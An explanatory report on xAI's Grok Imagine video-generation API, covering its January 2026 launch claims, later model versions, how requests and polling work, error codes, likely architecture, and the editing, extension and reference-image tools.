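# The Grok Imagine video API that xAI launched in January 2026

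## What xAI released in January 2026

Grok Imagine is an image and video generator from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that also makes the Grok chatbot. On 28 January 2026, xAI opened the generator to outside developers through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model for a per-use fee. Developers could generate a clip from a written description (text-to-video), generate one from a still picture (image-to-video), or edit existing footage. The clips had native audio, meaning that the model produced speech, effects and music together with the picture. In its announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), xAI claimed the state of the art on quality, cost and latency, which is the time from sending a request to having the finished clip.

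A video generator is a machine-learning model that has learned from existing footage how scenes look and move, and produces new footage on request. For example, someone can type a sentence about a paper boat on a rainy street and get back a few seconds of video showing that boat. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, noted in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* that xAI disclosed nothing about the technology behind its model or how it built the system.

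An API lets software request videos directly, whereas a person using a consumer app types a prompt and watches the result on a screen that xAI designed. A retailer can write a program that requests five hundred product clips overnight, and a maker of editing software can build the generator into its own product, where customers may never see the name Grok.

### The three claims

xAI rested its claim about quality on blind-vote rankings. A website shows a viewer two clips that different models made from the same prompt, hides the models' names, and asks which clip is better. From many such votes the site fits a score to each model, and the gap between two scores gives the share of votes that one model should expect against the other. Votes of this kind record what viewers like and carry no information about price or waiting time. xAI drew on two such rankings, one from the testing firm Artificial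 Analysis and one from LMArena, an organisation now called Arena.

The announcement included a table of the Artificial Analysis text-to-video ranking, with Grok Imagine in first place above Google's Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Sora 2. (OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora two months later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).) The table omitted models from the video companies Runway and Kling, which Artificial Analysis also ranked. Further down the page, the announcement compared Grok Imagine with Runway and Kling in a separate test of video editing.

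xAI presented cost and latency in charts that set each model's score against its price per second of video or against the seconds a developer waits. A model does well on these charts by combining a high score with a low price or a short wait, even if it isn't the cheapest or fastest. xAI credited early partners with the reasoning behind the charts, which is that a good model is of limited use if each attempt is slow and expensive, because people need several attempts to get the clip they want. This is a sensible account of how people use these tools, though it also suits a seller whose advantage might be price.

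xAI's claims about the API varied in strength. The line under the title was "State-of-the-art video generation across quality, cost, and latency." In the body text, xAI described the output as "on par with today's top providers", with speed and economy as the improvement. Matching Veo and Sora is a much easier standard to meet than beating every competitor. A day later, xAI went further in a post on X, quoted by TestingCatalog (2026), calling the service the "fastest" and "most powerful" video API in the world.

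The page is dated 28 January, and its Artificial Analysis figures are from midnight Pacific time at the start of that day. Its LMArena figures are from the afternoon of 4 February, so xAI revised the page at least once after publishing it. TestingCatalog's article, which quotes posts up to 31 January, describes the Artificial Analysis ranking and the editing test but does not mention LMArena. This suggests that xAI added the LMArena charts later and that the main claims were there from the start.

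### From Aurora to the API

xAI came to video by way of still pictures. In late 2024 people who asked Grok for an image got one from Flux, a model that xAI had not built. Then, one weekend in December, some users found a new option in the menu, Aurora, and by Sunday afternoon it had gone again. Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* (2024) includes Musk's explanation that Aurora was xAI's "internal image generation system" and still in beta. The company made it official within days. The Decoder (2024) reported that Aurora accepted pictures as well as text, so that it could alter an image directly, and that X planned to let users edit their own uploads. The editing tools of January 2026 apply the same idea to footage.

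Developers got each of these abilities later than the public did. xAI's developer *Release Notes* (2026) date the public beta of the API, which gave access to the Grok language models, to 4 November 2024. An image model followed on 19 March 2025, about three months after Aurora had reached users of X. During 2025 xAI also introduced Grok Imagine, a consumer product for making pictures and short videos in the Grok app and on X. xAI added video to the API on 28 January 2026, while the company faced a scandal over sexual images that users had made of real people without their consent.

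The log's entry for that day also covers a revamped image generator, which is why xAI called the release a bundle of APIs. At launch, developers could request clips of 1 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p (854 by 480 or 1,280 by 720 pixels), in several aspect ratios from vertical phone video to widescreen. On the same date, xAI opened a Batch API for customers who want to submit large volumes of requests at once. The Batch API did not accept video jobs until 15 March, so for the first six weeks developers had to submit each video request separately.

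### The app release five days later

On 2 February 2026 xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, an upgrade to the consumer product, and many reports have since treated this release and the API launch as one event. TechSpot (2026) described longer clips, higher resolution and clearer audio for people who prompt Grok on X, and dated the API separately, to late January. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) also placed the API a few days earlier. Less careful reports include eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies*, which described the API as arriving "alongside" the new model, and DeepLearning.AI's, which treated the app and API as one product with two sets of limits.

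| | Grok Imagine API | Grok Imagine 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 28 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
| Who uses it | Developers, through their own programs | People using Grok's website and app, and X |
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Resolution | 480p or 720p | Up to 720p |
| Charge | Per second of video | No charge per clip |

Treating the two products as one is understandable because xAI gave them the same name within a week, and its API announcement has a passage addressed to creators, educators and parents, few of whom will ever use an API. The two may well run on the same model, but xAI did not say so in the API announcement, which never mentions a version 1.0, or in the posts about 1.0 that TechSpot reproduced.

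TechSpot noticed that lip movements did not always match the speech in xAI's own demonstration clips for Grok Imagine 1.0, and quoted Oliver Campbell of the games company Capcom, who found that one of his clips got "very messy" at ten seconds. Both observations concern the app. They probably also apply to the API, where clips can be 50% longer, assuming the models are the same. The price that DeepLearning.AI gave for "Grok Imagine 1.0" is what developers pay through the API, which is very different from what someone pays to make a clip on X.

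### The figure of 1.245 billion videos

In the post that introduced version 1.0, xAI wrote that Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 41 million a day. The API had been out for only five of those days, so the figure doesn't measure how much developers were using it. The Tech Outlook misreported the figure as "1,245 billion".

The clip count for the 30 days before 2 February mainly measures use of the consumer product. The period began on 3 January, and the API was open to the public for only about the last five days of it. To account for even 1% of the clips, developers would have had to generate roughly 2.5 million a day from the first day. xAI did not publish a split between app and API, so the developers' share is unknown, but it is very unlikely to have been large.

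Version 1.0 came out on the day the count ended, so nearly all of the 1.245 billion clips came from its predecessor, which made shorter, lower-resolution videos. Users also paid nothing for each extra clip. The figure is good evidence that xAI could run video generation at an enormous scale and that users of Grok and X wanted it, but it has little bearing on whether businesses would pay for it by the second.

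### Names and versions

"Grok Imagine" can mean the app, the API or the family of models behind them. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by naming an exact model in each request, and the video model at launch was grok-imagine-video. The label "1.0" comes from the app. The next number, 1.5, is used in both the app and the API, though xAI put a separately named variant, Video 1.5 Fast, into the apps. The speed gain it advertised in June was for that variant.

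The company has also changed its name, from xAI to SpaceXAI after its sale to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and then to SpaceXSI. An early-September copy of xAI's *Release Notes* has "SpaceXAI" in its recent entries and "xAI" in many older ones. By the version of 2 November, the company had replaced both with "SpaceXSI", even in a December 2024 entry about a partnership it had signed as xAI. The log is therefore a good guide to dates but not to the names used at the time. The Python software kit is still called xai_sdk, and xAI remains the clearest name for the developer throughout.

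- **28 January 2026.** grok-imagine-video enters the API. In November it was still the model that xAI's documentation prescribed for editing a video or extending one.
- **2 February 2026.** Grok Imagine 1.0 reaches the app. SpaceX buys xAI the same day, in a deal that Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called unconventional.
- **3 June 2026.** grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview enters the API. It needs a starting picture and works at up to 720p, as xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) explains.
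- **16 June 2026.** The finished grok-imagine-video-1.5 replaces the preview, with xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) promising better motion, physics and sound. It still needs a starting picture, so developers who have only text must stay with the January model for another six weeks.
- **31 July 2026.** Version 1.5 gains text-to-video, 1080p output, and reference-to-video, in which supplied pictures guide who or what appears without having to be the first frame. For a text-only request it first makes a still image and then animates it.
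- **4 October 2026.** Musk agrees to a suggestion on X that SpaceXAI become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He gives no timetable, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).
- **By 13 November 2026.** grok-imagine-video-1.5-lite is available. xAI's *Video Generation*, a documentation page updated that day, recommends it for simple videos as the model with the lowest price per second. The release log has no entry for it, but xAI left the two June releases out of the log too, so the omission does not help to date it.
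- **November 2026.** The company lays off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, where their employer appears under yet another name, the SpaceX Super Intelligence group.

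## How a request becomes a video

To get a clip from xAI, a developer's program sends a short message that names a model and describes a scene. It receives an ID, which it uses to collect the finished file later. xAI has kept this process since January 2026 while adding models and raising limits. The company documents the request in detail, including the error codes, but has published almost nothing about how its model turns text into video. Most of what outsiders know about that comes from an interview with a former engineer and one note in the documentation.

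### One job from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a ten-second video of a lighthouse in a storm, in widescreen at 720p. The developer's program sends a POST request, a web request that submits data, to `/v1/videos/generations` on xAI's server. The request contains five fields and a secret key that identifies the developer's account.

| Field | Value in this example | What the API accepts | Default |
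|---|---|---|---|
| `model` | `grok-imagine-video-1.5` | The exact name of a video model | – |
| `prompt` | "A lighthouse in a storm, waves breaking over the rocks" | Text | None; a text-only request must have a prompt |
| `duration` | 10 | 1 to 15 seconds | 8 |
| `aspect_ratio` | 16:9 | Nine shapes, from vertical phone video to wide banners | 16:9 |
| `resolution` | 720p | 480p, 720p or 1080p, depending on the model | 480p |

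If a developer leaves out the last three fields, the API returns an eight-second video at 480p, the resolution xAI describes as faster to process.

The server first replies with only a `request_id`, a long string of letters and digits. To check on the video, the program sends a GET request to `/v1/videos/{request_id}`, replacing `{request_id}` with the actual ID. It repeats this every few seconds, a process called polling. Each reply contains a status. "Pending" means xAI is still making the clip, "done" means it is ready, and "failed" means there will be no clip.

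Once the status is "done", the reply also includes a link to an MP4 file, the clip's length, the name of the model and a flag showing whether the clip passed moderation. Since 30 April 2026, it has also included the exact cost of the request. A sample reply in Apidog's *How to use the Grok text to video API* has a progress figure too, which is 100 for a finished clip.

Most developers never write the polling loop themselves. xAI's Python kit and the AI SDK, a JavaScript toolkit from the hosting company Vercel, submit the job, poll and return the finished clip with a single command. Both wait up to ten minutes by default. The Python kit checks every second and the AI SDK every five seconds.

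The wait is usually much shorter. *SpaceXSI* (2026), a page from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, gives a median of 32.4 seconds for version 1.5. If the lighthouse clip took that long, the Python program would detect it at the 33-second check and the JavaScript program at 35 seconds. The two-second difference hardly matters to someone making one clip, and the JavaScript program sends about a fifth as many requests.

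If ten minutes pass without a clip, the Python kit raises a `TimeoutError` and the AI SDK stops waiting. The limit applies only to how long the program waits, so reaching it doesn't mean the job failed. A developer who started the job with the separate `start()` command has the `request_id` and can check the job's status before requesting the clip again. Developers can also raise the limit, and xAI's example for a 15-second clip allows 15 minutes. Developers who write their own loop have no limit unless they add one.

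The link to the finished file is temporary. xAI tells developers to download the clip promptly but does not say how long the link lasts for ordinary requests. Links from Batch API jobs last one hour, according to the release log. On 10 June, xAI added an option to save each clip to xAI's file storage and, optionally, publish a permanent link.

### Why the video does not come back at once

xAI tells developers to allow up to several minutes for a clip. Detailed scenes, longer clips and higher resolutions all take more time, and so does editing existing footage. Web connections that sit silent for minutes tend to break, and a program that lost its connection would lose the reply too. With an ID in hand, the program can disconnect, restart or do other work while xAI's machines are busy. It can also start several jobs together, and xAI's guide includes a sample program that orders three clips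 simultaneously.

OpenAI's video API used the same pattern, with slightly more informative statuses. It labeled a waiting job "queued" and a running job "in_progress", whereas xAI uses "pending" for both.

Programs have to match the API's status words exactly. At launch, TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok Imagine API for text to video and editing tools* described the API as OpenAI-compatible. xAI's documentation gives the status of a finished clip as "done", but Glama's *Video Generation and Edit*, a third-party guide from February 2026, lists it as "completed", which is OpenAI's word. A program built from Glama's list could keep polling long after its video was ready.

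The sample programs in xAI's *Video Overview*, written for the January model, stop polling when the status is "done" or "expired". The current guide lists "failed" but not "expired". A program that still uses the older loop would poll a failed job forever.

### When a job fails

A failed job comes back with an error code and a short message. xAI documents five codes:

- **`invalid_argument`**: Something in the request is wrong, such as an unsupported duration, an unusable picture, an overlong prompt or a conflict between two modes. Content that moderation blocks gets this code too. The developer has to change the request before sending it again.
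- **`permission_denied`**: The key or the team behind it lacks access to the operation. The developer should check that the key belongs to the right team.
- **`failed_precondition`**: The chosen model can't do what the request asks. Requesting 1080p from the January model is one example, and asking version 1.5 to edit footage is another. A different model or setting fixes it.
- **`service_unavailable`**: xAI has more video work than it can handle at that moment. The same request may succeed later.
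- **`internal_error`**: Something broke on xAI's side. The developer should retry and, if the error persists, send the `request_id` to xAI's support staff.

A program can therefore retry automatically after the last two codes, ideally with a longer pause before each new attempt. Retrying after any of the first three wastes time, since the same request will fail for the same reason. The code `invalid_argument` covers both typing mistakes and blocked scenes, so a program has to use the message as well as the code to give its user a helpful explanation.

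The server immediately rejects the first POST request and issues no `request_id` if the key is wrong, the model name doesn't exist or the developer has exceeded the rate limit. A careful program therefore checks for errors after this request and again during polling. xAI's short Python sample skips the first check and reads the `request_id` directly from the reply, so a developer with a mistyped key would see a confusing crash about a missing field. Of these early errors, only the rate limit error goes away if the developer waits.

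A company that requests hundreds of clips overnight should expect a few to fail. Over one three-day period, OpenRouter could always reach version 1.5 but measured its availability at 98.13%, a figure that falls with every error or empty response. Some of those errors may have come from bad requests rather than faults at xAI.

### Starting from a picture

For image-to-video, the developer sends the request to the same path and adds an `image` field with a link to a picture, which becomes the opening frame. Since June the field can also point to a file in xAI's storage, so the picture doesn't have to be public. Including the field selects this mode, and the `request_id`, polling and error codes work as before.

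When a request includes a starting picture, the prompt only needs to describe what moves, because the picture already fixes the people, the setting and the light. In xAI's example, the picture is a still of a waterfall and the prompt is "Make the water crash down and slowly pan out the camera". The developer can also leave out the prompt, in which case the model determines the motion.

According to xAI, the clip always matches the input picture's aspect ratio, and the API ignores the `aspect_ratio` field. Vercel, in the documentation for its own tools, says that an explicit aspect ratio overrides the picture's. The two companies may have been describing different versions, since Vercel also says that pinning the last frame isn't supported, and version 1.5 now supports it. Cropping the picture to the intended shape before sending it is the safe choice.

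### What happens on the server

The January announcement called Grok Imagine a "video-audio generative model" but did not explain how it works. The best public account comes from Ethan He, an engineer who had worked on NVIDIA's Cosmos video model, joined xAI in mid-2025 and has since left. In *Why Video Agent models are next*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Ethan He recalled that xAI had no video data, infrastructure or model at the time, and that a few engineers built the first version, Grok Imagine 0.9, in three months. Ethan He said of the method, "I cannot comment specifically how xAI did", but called the process "quite standard" and explained it with examples from Cosmos. The rest of this section therefore describes the usual method, which xAI may or may not have used.

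A ten-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second, the usual rate for film, contains about 221 million pixels. That is far too many for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to process one at a time. Developers therefore first train a compressor that turns small blocks of video into short lists of numbers, and a matching decoder that turns the lists back into pixels. Ethan He described one compressor whose blocks are eight pixels wide, eight pixels high and four frames deep, so each list represents 256 pixels. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the compressor can merge them while losing little detail.

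In Cosmos, five seconds of video came to roughly 50,000 to 60,000 units even after compression. An ordinary transformer compares every unit with every other, so doubling the length of a clip more than doubles the number of comparisons. This is likely one reason why xAI and its competitors sell clips of a few seconds and why longer clips take longer to make.

The second problem is teaching the model to connect words with images. Online titles describe videos poorly. Ethan He gave the example of a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore have people, and later other AI models, write captions that describe everything in view. The standard for Cosmos was that a blind person should be able to picture the scene from the caption. Developers usually train on still images first, because images cost less to process and a billion of them cover far more vocabulary than the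 videos the same budget would pay for.

A model trained on such captions takes short prompts very literally. Given only the word "cat", it may produce a motionless cat on a white background. Many services use a language model to expand the prompt into a full description, and in Cosmos this rewriter was larger than the video model. xAI has not said whether it rewrites prompts sent through the API. Either way, a developer is more likely to get a particular background or camera movement by including it in the prompt.

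#### Diffusion

Most video generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to compressed clips and train the network to remove it. To make a new clip, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt, until a clean compressed clip remains for the decoder. Each step refines the whole clip.

This can take about 100 steps, or 1,000 for older designs. To save time, developers use step distillation, which trains a second model to reach the original's result in fewer steps. Cosmos had versions that needed only four or eight. When the podcast's hosts remarked on the speed of Grok's image generator, Ethan He's reasons included distillation, the lack of a long "thinking" stage, and the skill of the engineers who run the models. Step distillation only makes sense for a model that removes noise in steps, so his answer is a hint that xAI uses diffusion somewhere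 in its system. But he was speaking loosely about still images, and his answer doesn't establish how the video model works.

#### Autoregressive generation

An autoregressive model produces its output in order, with each piece depending on the ones before it, as a chatbot does with words. In video, a piece might be a patch of one frame, a whole frame or a few seconds of footage. The system can show the beginning while still generating the rest, which suits games and live conversation. But an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

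The interview summary in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* credits diffusion transformers with better video quality than autoregressive models. The Sora developers interviewed were not neutral, because they had built a product on diffusion. Ethan He described systems that combine the two designs, with a language model planning the result and a diffusion component drawing it. One of the hosts guessed from the conversation that Grok's image generator did not combine them, and Ethan He again declined to comment.

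The API's behaviour gives little indication of whether the model uses diffusion or autoregression. Developers can't watch a clip until it is complete, as expected with diffusion, but a company could also hold back an autoregressive clip until the end, perhaps to check it against its content rules.

### The claim that Grok Imagine runs on Aurora

Several websites state the design as fact. ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Guide* lists the engine of version 1.5 as "xAI Aurora autoregressive, trained on 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs". Aurora is the image generator that xAI introduced in December 2024. Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month* describes it as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of output. That description concerns still images, though, and doesn't establish that Aurora makes the videos.

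No primary source has turned up for the claim about video. xAI mentions neither Aurora nor the figure of 110,000 chips in its launch announcement, release log or current video guides. Ethan He recalled that there was "no model" in mid-2025, when Aurora was already several months old, which suggests that the team built something new. But he also said that developers normally build a video model on top of an image model, so Aurora could have been a starting point. The claim may be true, but without confirmation the specification is best treated as a guess.

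Ethan He says the biggest gains in quality came from finding small bugs in the data and the training process, and that new algorithms contributed less. The choice of design might therefore matter less than it seems, and two companies that chose the same one could get very different videos.

### How the sound gets made

Grok Imagine has had native audio since version 0.9, which Ethan He described as joint audio and video generation and believed to be the first such model in large-scale use. Some video tools instead make a silent clip and leave the sound to a separate program, which has to time sounds such as a door slam from the finished pictures. When xAI released version 1.5 in June, it said that effects, ambience and dialogue all came from "the same pass", according to The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5*.

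A typical joint diffusion model compresses sound into units, much as it does pictures, and removes noise from both at once. At each step the sound and the picture can influence each other, so the thud of a footstep can coincide with the foot landing. xAI hasn't said whether its model works this way.

Matching the timing of sound to video was one of the main difficulties. A caption can describe a video well without specifying when each thing happens, but a voice even slightly behind the lips looks wrong. Ethan He also pointed out that speech resembles text, with distinct units in sequence, while music varies continuously and is harder to model in the same way. Good training captions were also scarce, because most AI models that can describe a video cannot process its sound, and those that can are poor at describing rhythm and tone. Captioning therefore took a lot of human labelling.

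Every clip comes with sound unless the request sets `generate_audio` to false. Advertisers who plan to add their own music or narration would want the silent option.

### The hidden still in version 1.5

When version 1.5 receives a text-only request, it makes a still picture and then animates it. Making the picture is the only step xAI has disclosed. The developer sends one request and receives only the video. *xAI Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to xAI's documentation, dates the disclosure to 6 August, six days after version 1.5 gained text-to-video. xAI added the detail to its 31 July release note at the same time.

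The apps may have worked this way earlier. Build Fast with AI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Review 2026* noted that Grok's website and apps accepted text prompts while the API preview still needed a starting picture. Generating a still from the prompt first would explain the difference, but xAI has not said whether the apps did this.

The hidden still becomes the opening frame and sets the composition, faces, colours and camera position, but the developer can't approve or reject it. If the lighthouse has two lamps, the developer finds out only after xAI has rendered all ten seconds, and has to request a new video to try again. Developers can avoid this by generating a picture with xAI's image model, or any other, correcting it until it looks right and then submitting it for image-to-video. This takes an extra request, but most of the trial and error happens on stills, which are cheaper than clips.

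Generating a still image first and then animating it also affects which errors are likely. A prompt often describes a sequence, such as a woman entering an empty room, and the image model has to reduce it to one moment. It could easily put the woman in the room from the start, and the animation would then begin from the wrong situation. Misspelled signs and extra objects in the still would tend to persist, because the animation is supposed to preserve what is there. Errors in motion come from the animation step, and a better still won't necessarily prevent them.

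OpenRouter ran a set of test prompts through nearly 30 video models, and the results for version 1.5 fit this account only loosely. It tied for first place on a shop sign that had to stay readable as the camera approached, a task that depends heavily on a good opening frame. It tied for 17th of 28 on five candles going out one by one, and for 22nd on a woman who had to walk behind a pillar and come out in the same clothes. Both tasks depend on what happens later in the clip, but so does a traffic light changing colour in the right order, where it tied for first. It tied for 25th of 27 when given a picture of a steaming mug and asked to keep everything except the steam still, so a correct first frame did not guarantee a good result. Each skill was tested with only one prompt, so these ranks are weak evidence.

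### Limits by version

Many descriptions of the Grok Imagine API mix features from different months. In January, the API offered one video model with three modes. Most of the features xAI now advertises came later, and the newest model still cannot do two things that the oldest can.

| | grok-imagine-video at launch, January 2026 | Later additions to grok-imagine-video | grok-imagine-video-1.5, November 2026 | grok-imagine-video-1.5-lite, November 2026 |
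|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1–15 seconds | Up to 10 seconds with reference pictures; extensions of 2–10 seconds | 1–15 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
| Resolution | 480p or 720p | No change | 480p, 720p or native 1080p; up to 720p with reference pictures | 480p or 720p; 1080p by upscaling |
| Audio | Native | No change | Native, with lip-synced speech and optional preset voices | Native, with lip-synced speech |
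| Text-to-video | Yes | – | Yes, since 31 July | Yes |
| Image-to-video | Yes | – | Yes, since the June preview | Yes |
| Other modes | Editing of clips up to 8.7 seconds | Reference-to-video and extension | Reference-to-video and pinned frames | None listed |

Version 1.5 generates 1080p video directly, whereas the lite version generates a 720p clip and enlarges it. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and enlarging the clip adds pixels without adding the same real detail. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* advertises the lite model as "up to 1080p" without mentioning the upscaling, which is described in the separate guide to video generation.

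xAI has also added two aspect ratios to the seven that TestingCatalog listed at launch: 21:9 for cinematic widescreen and 5:2 for banners. A post by Ethan He in TestingCatalog's article included 20:9, which is not in the current guide.

On 1 August Tech Dev Notes reported that xAI had rewritten its examples to use version 1.5 instead of the January model. Editing and extension still run only on the January model. A product that generates clips in 1080p and lets customers edit them therefore has to use both models, and the edited clips will be no more than 720p.

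## Editing footage and steering a clip with pictures

When the API launched in January 2026, its only tool for existing footage was editing, which changes a supplied video according to a written instruction. xAI later added extension, which continues a video past its end, and several ways to steer a new clip with pictures and voices. Because editing and extension still need the January model, a developer who combines the tools often has to switch models partway through.

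| Tool | In the API since | Model | What the developer supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 28 January 2026 | January model | A video of up to 8.7 seconds and an instruction | The same video with the change |
| Extension | 24 March | January model | A video of 2–15 seconds and a prompt | The original plus 2–10 new seconds, in one file |
| Reference-to-video | 24 March; 31 July on version 1.5 | Both | Pictures of people, things or places | A new clip of up to 10 seconds, or 15 on version 1.5 |
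| Preset voices | 31 July | Version 1.5 | Up to three voices from xAI's list | A new clip in which characters speak with those voices |
| Pinned last frame and keyframes | Between August and 13 November | Version 1.5 | Pictures, with times for the keyframes | A new clip that passes through those pictures |

The March dates come from Basenor's *Grok API Now Supports Multi-Image Video & Extension* (2026), an article on a site for Tesla owners that cites a post by Grok's account on X. xAI left video extension out of its release log. Tech Dev Notes did not include pinned frames in the list of modes it recorded on 1 August, but they appear in xAI's documentation of 13 November.

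### Editing

To edit a video, a developer sends the footage with an instruction such as "Give the woman a silver necklace". At launch, xAI advertised that users could add, remove or swap objects, change colours, turn a sunny scene foggy or wintry, and restyle the whole video. They could also animate line drawings, or act out a scene on camera and transfer the performance to another character. The tool can alter footage of real people, subject to xAI's content rules.

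Without editing, a user would have to generate the clip again, which changes the good parts along with the bad. HeyGen, a video company that adopted the API early, said its users could now make quick fixes with a prompt "instead of completely leaving it to luck".

The source video must be an MP4 file of no more than 8.7 seconds, according to xAI's guide *Video Editing*, updated in November. The output copies the source's length, aspect ratio and resolution, so the developer can't set them. If the source is above 720p, xAI shrinks it to 720p.

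The 8.7-second limit is also well short of the 15 seconds that xAI's models can generate. To edit a 15-second clip, a developer has to cut it in two, edit each half separately and rejoin them. The two requests may not produce the same shade of red.

Editing a clip doesn't change its audio in Kaiber, a creative tool that uses the API, according to Phil's help page *Edit Video with Grok Imagine in Kaiber Canvas*. If that is true of the API in general, an edit that adds a dog to a clip won't add the sound of barking.

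xAI has become more careful about how much of the source an edit preserves. An earlier version of xAI's *Video Editing* promised "strong scene preservation" and used short sample prompts, such as the one about the necklace. The November version promises only to keep everything else "as close to the source as it can" and advises developers to list what must stay the same. Its sample prompt asks for a red dress and then names the woman's face, hands, pose and background as things to leave alone. xAI hasn't explained the new advice, but it would make sense if developers had been getting changes they didn't ask for.

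Tests of other editing models give an idea of what those changes might look like. *IVEBench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight research models, not including Grok, and found that all of them tended to misjudge which part of the picture to change. Shapes warped, outlines blurred and textures flickered. The models did reasonably well at changing a subject, its attributes or the visual style, but poorly at changing the number of objects, how something moved or the camera position.

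StableV2V often carried out the instruction but altered things it should have kept, while InsV2V tended to leave the footage mostly unchanged when the instruction was unfamiliar. Grok's editor is a newer commercial product and may make fewer of these mistakes, but both are worth checking for in any edited clip.

### Extension

Extension returns one file containing the original footage followed by the new part. The `duration` field sets only the length of the new part, which is six seconds by default. In an example from xAI's *Video Extension*, adding five seconds to a 10-second video produces a 15-second one. As with editing, the output keeps the source's aspect ratio and resolution, up to 720p.

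An extended clip can run at most 25 seconds, from a 15-second source and a 10-second extension. That is too long to extend again, so a developer who wants to continue has to cut a piece from the end, extend it, and join everything in other software.

xAI describes the new footage as continuing from the last frame, and Replicate's *Grok Imagine Video Extension*, a page from a company that hosts AI models, describes the model as reading that frame. xAI hasn't said whether the model also uses earlier frames. If it doesn't, it has to work out everything from one still picture. A frame of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, and someone who has walked out of the shot may come back with a different face. A still picture also carries no sound, so a character's voice could change at the join.

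Developers can reduce these risks by trimming the source so that its last frame shows the important people and objects facing the camera. They can also describe in the prompt movement that the frame can't show, such as "the ball falls into the water".

This feature reached the Grok app on 2 March as "Extend from Frame" (Basenor, *Grok Can Now Extend AI Videos*, 2026), about three weeks before developers could use it.

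### Reference pictures and preset voices

An image-to-video clip has to open on the supplied picture, which is awkward for a shop that has a photo of a jacket on a hanger and wants a video of someone wearing it. With reference-to-video, the shop can supply separate pictures of the jacket, a person and a street, and the model composes a new scene from them. In a sample request from xAI, a fashion model from one picture walks onto a runway wearing a shirt from another. The prompt identifies each picture with a numbered tag.

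The main attraction is consistency across clips. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) suggests keeping either the character or the scene the same while changing the other. An advertiser could use the same presenter in ten clips without filming anyone.

The same announcement claims that each reference "locks one thing in place". xAI's earlier guide said only that references "influence what appears in the video", which is probably more accurate. The model redraws the jacket from a new angle and in new light, so it can get a button or a logo wrong.

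When xAI added support for reference pictures in March, the January model accepted up to seven. Version 1.5 started with the same limit in July, and by November xAI had doubled that version's limit to 14. Both models are limited to 720p when using reference pictures.

Version 1.5 can also give up to three speakers preset voices from xAI's text-to-speech list. The feature was limited to trusted partners in the United States when it appeared at the end of July. Within a week, xAI had opened the preset voices to developers generally, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Developers who wanted to use their own recordings still needed trusted-partner status and had to send xAI a request. xAI now advertises "3 voice references" for version 1.5, which could lead developers to think they can upload any voice.

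### Pinned frames and keyframes

Pinned frames set exactly what a clip shows at chosen moments, whereas reference pictures leave the timing and manner of something's appearance to the model. A developer can supply the exact last frame of a clip, with or without the first, and version 1.5 generates the movement that leads there. Using the same picture for both makes the clip end where it began, which is useful for a looping banner.

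A developer can also use keyframes, each a picture with a time, to set what appears at moments inside the clip. xAI allows up to four keyframes per request, so a clip that also has a first and last frame can have six set pictures. The prompt is optional in all these cases, since the pictures may be enough to convey the story.

The times must be multiples of a third of a second. Suppose an advertiser wants a bottle to open on a drumbeat at 2.5 seconds. The nearest times are 2⅓ and 2⅔ seconds, each a sixth of a second from the beat, or four frames at 24 frames a second. A viewer might notice the gap, but the advertiser can fix it by shifting the music slightly when adding it afterwards.

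Developers can combine pinned frames with reference pictures and voices on version 1.5, but the January model rejects them. When a request has a starting picture along with a last frame or keyframes, xAI treats it as reference-to-video, which limits the clip to 720p.

Pinned frames set what the clip shows at particular moments, and the model invents everything between them. If a mug's handle is on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, the model has to turn the mug, move the camera or morph the handle from one side to the other. Pictures from the same photo session are likely to work better than pictures from different sources.

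### A product clip in three steps

Suppose a retailer has photos of a green kettle and a kitchen. The retailer wants a short advertisement in which someone fills the kettle and pours tea, and then a version with a red kettle. The retailer could generate a clip from the photos, extend it, and then edit the kettle's colour.

1. **Generate.** The retailer sends both photos as references to version 1.5, which could make a clip of up to 15 seconds. But the finished video has to fit the editor's limit of 8.7 seconds, and an extension adds at least two, so the first clip can't be longer than 6.7 seconds. The retailer chooses five. The resolution is 720p, the maximum with references.
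2. **Extend.** The retailer sends the clip to the January model and asks for three more seconds, in which the person pours the tea. The model could add up to ten, but the editor couldn't then take the whole video. The extension request contains the clip, a prompt and a length, so the original photo of the kettle no longer guides the result.
3. **Edit.** The eight-second video goes to the January model again, with an instruction to make the kettle red and keep everything else the same. The edited video is also eight seconds long and 720p.

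If version 1.5 misspells the brand name on the kettle in the first step and the name is visible in the last frame, the extension will probably repeat the misspelling. If the kettle has turned away by then and turns back later, the January model may have to make up a name, and the video could contain two different spellings. In the third step, the instruction to keep everything else the same also tells the model to keep the mistake. The retailer can ask for a correction in another edit, but small text on a moving object is easy to get wrong. Starting again from the first step is safer, though it loses the extension and the edit.

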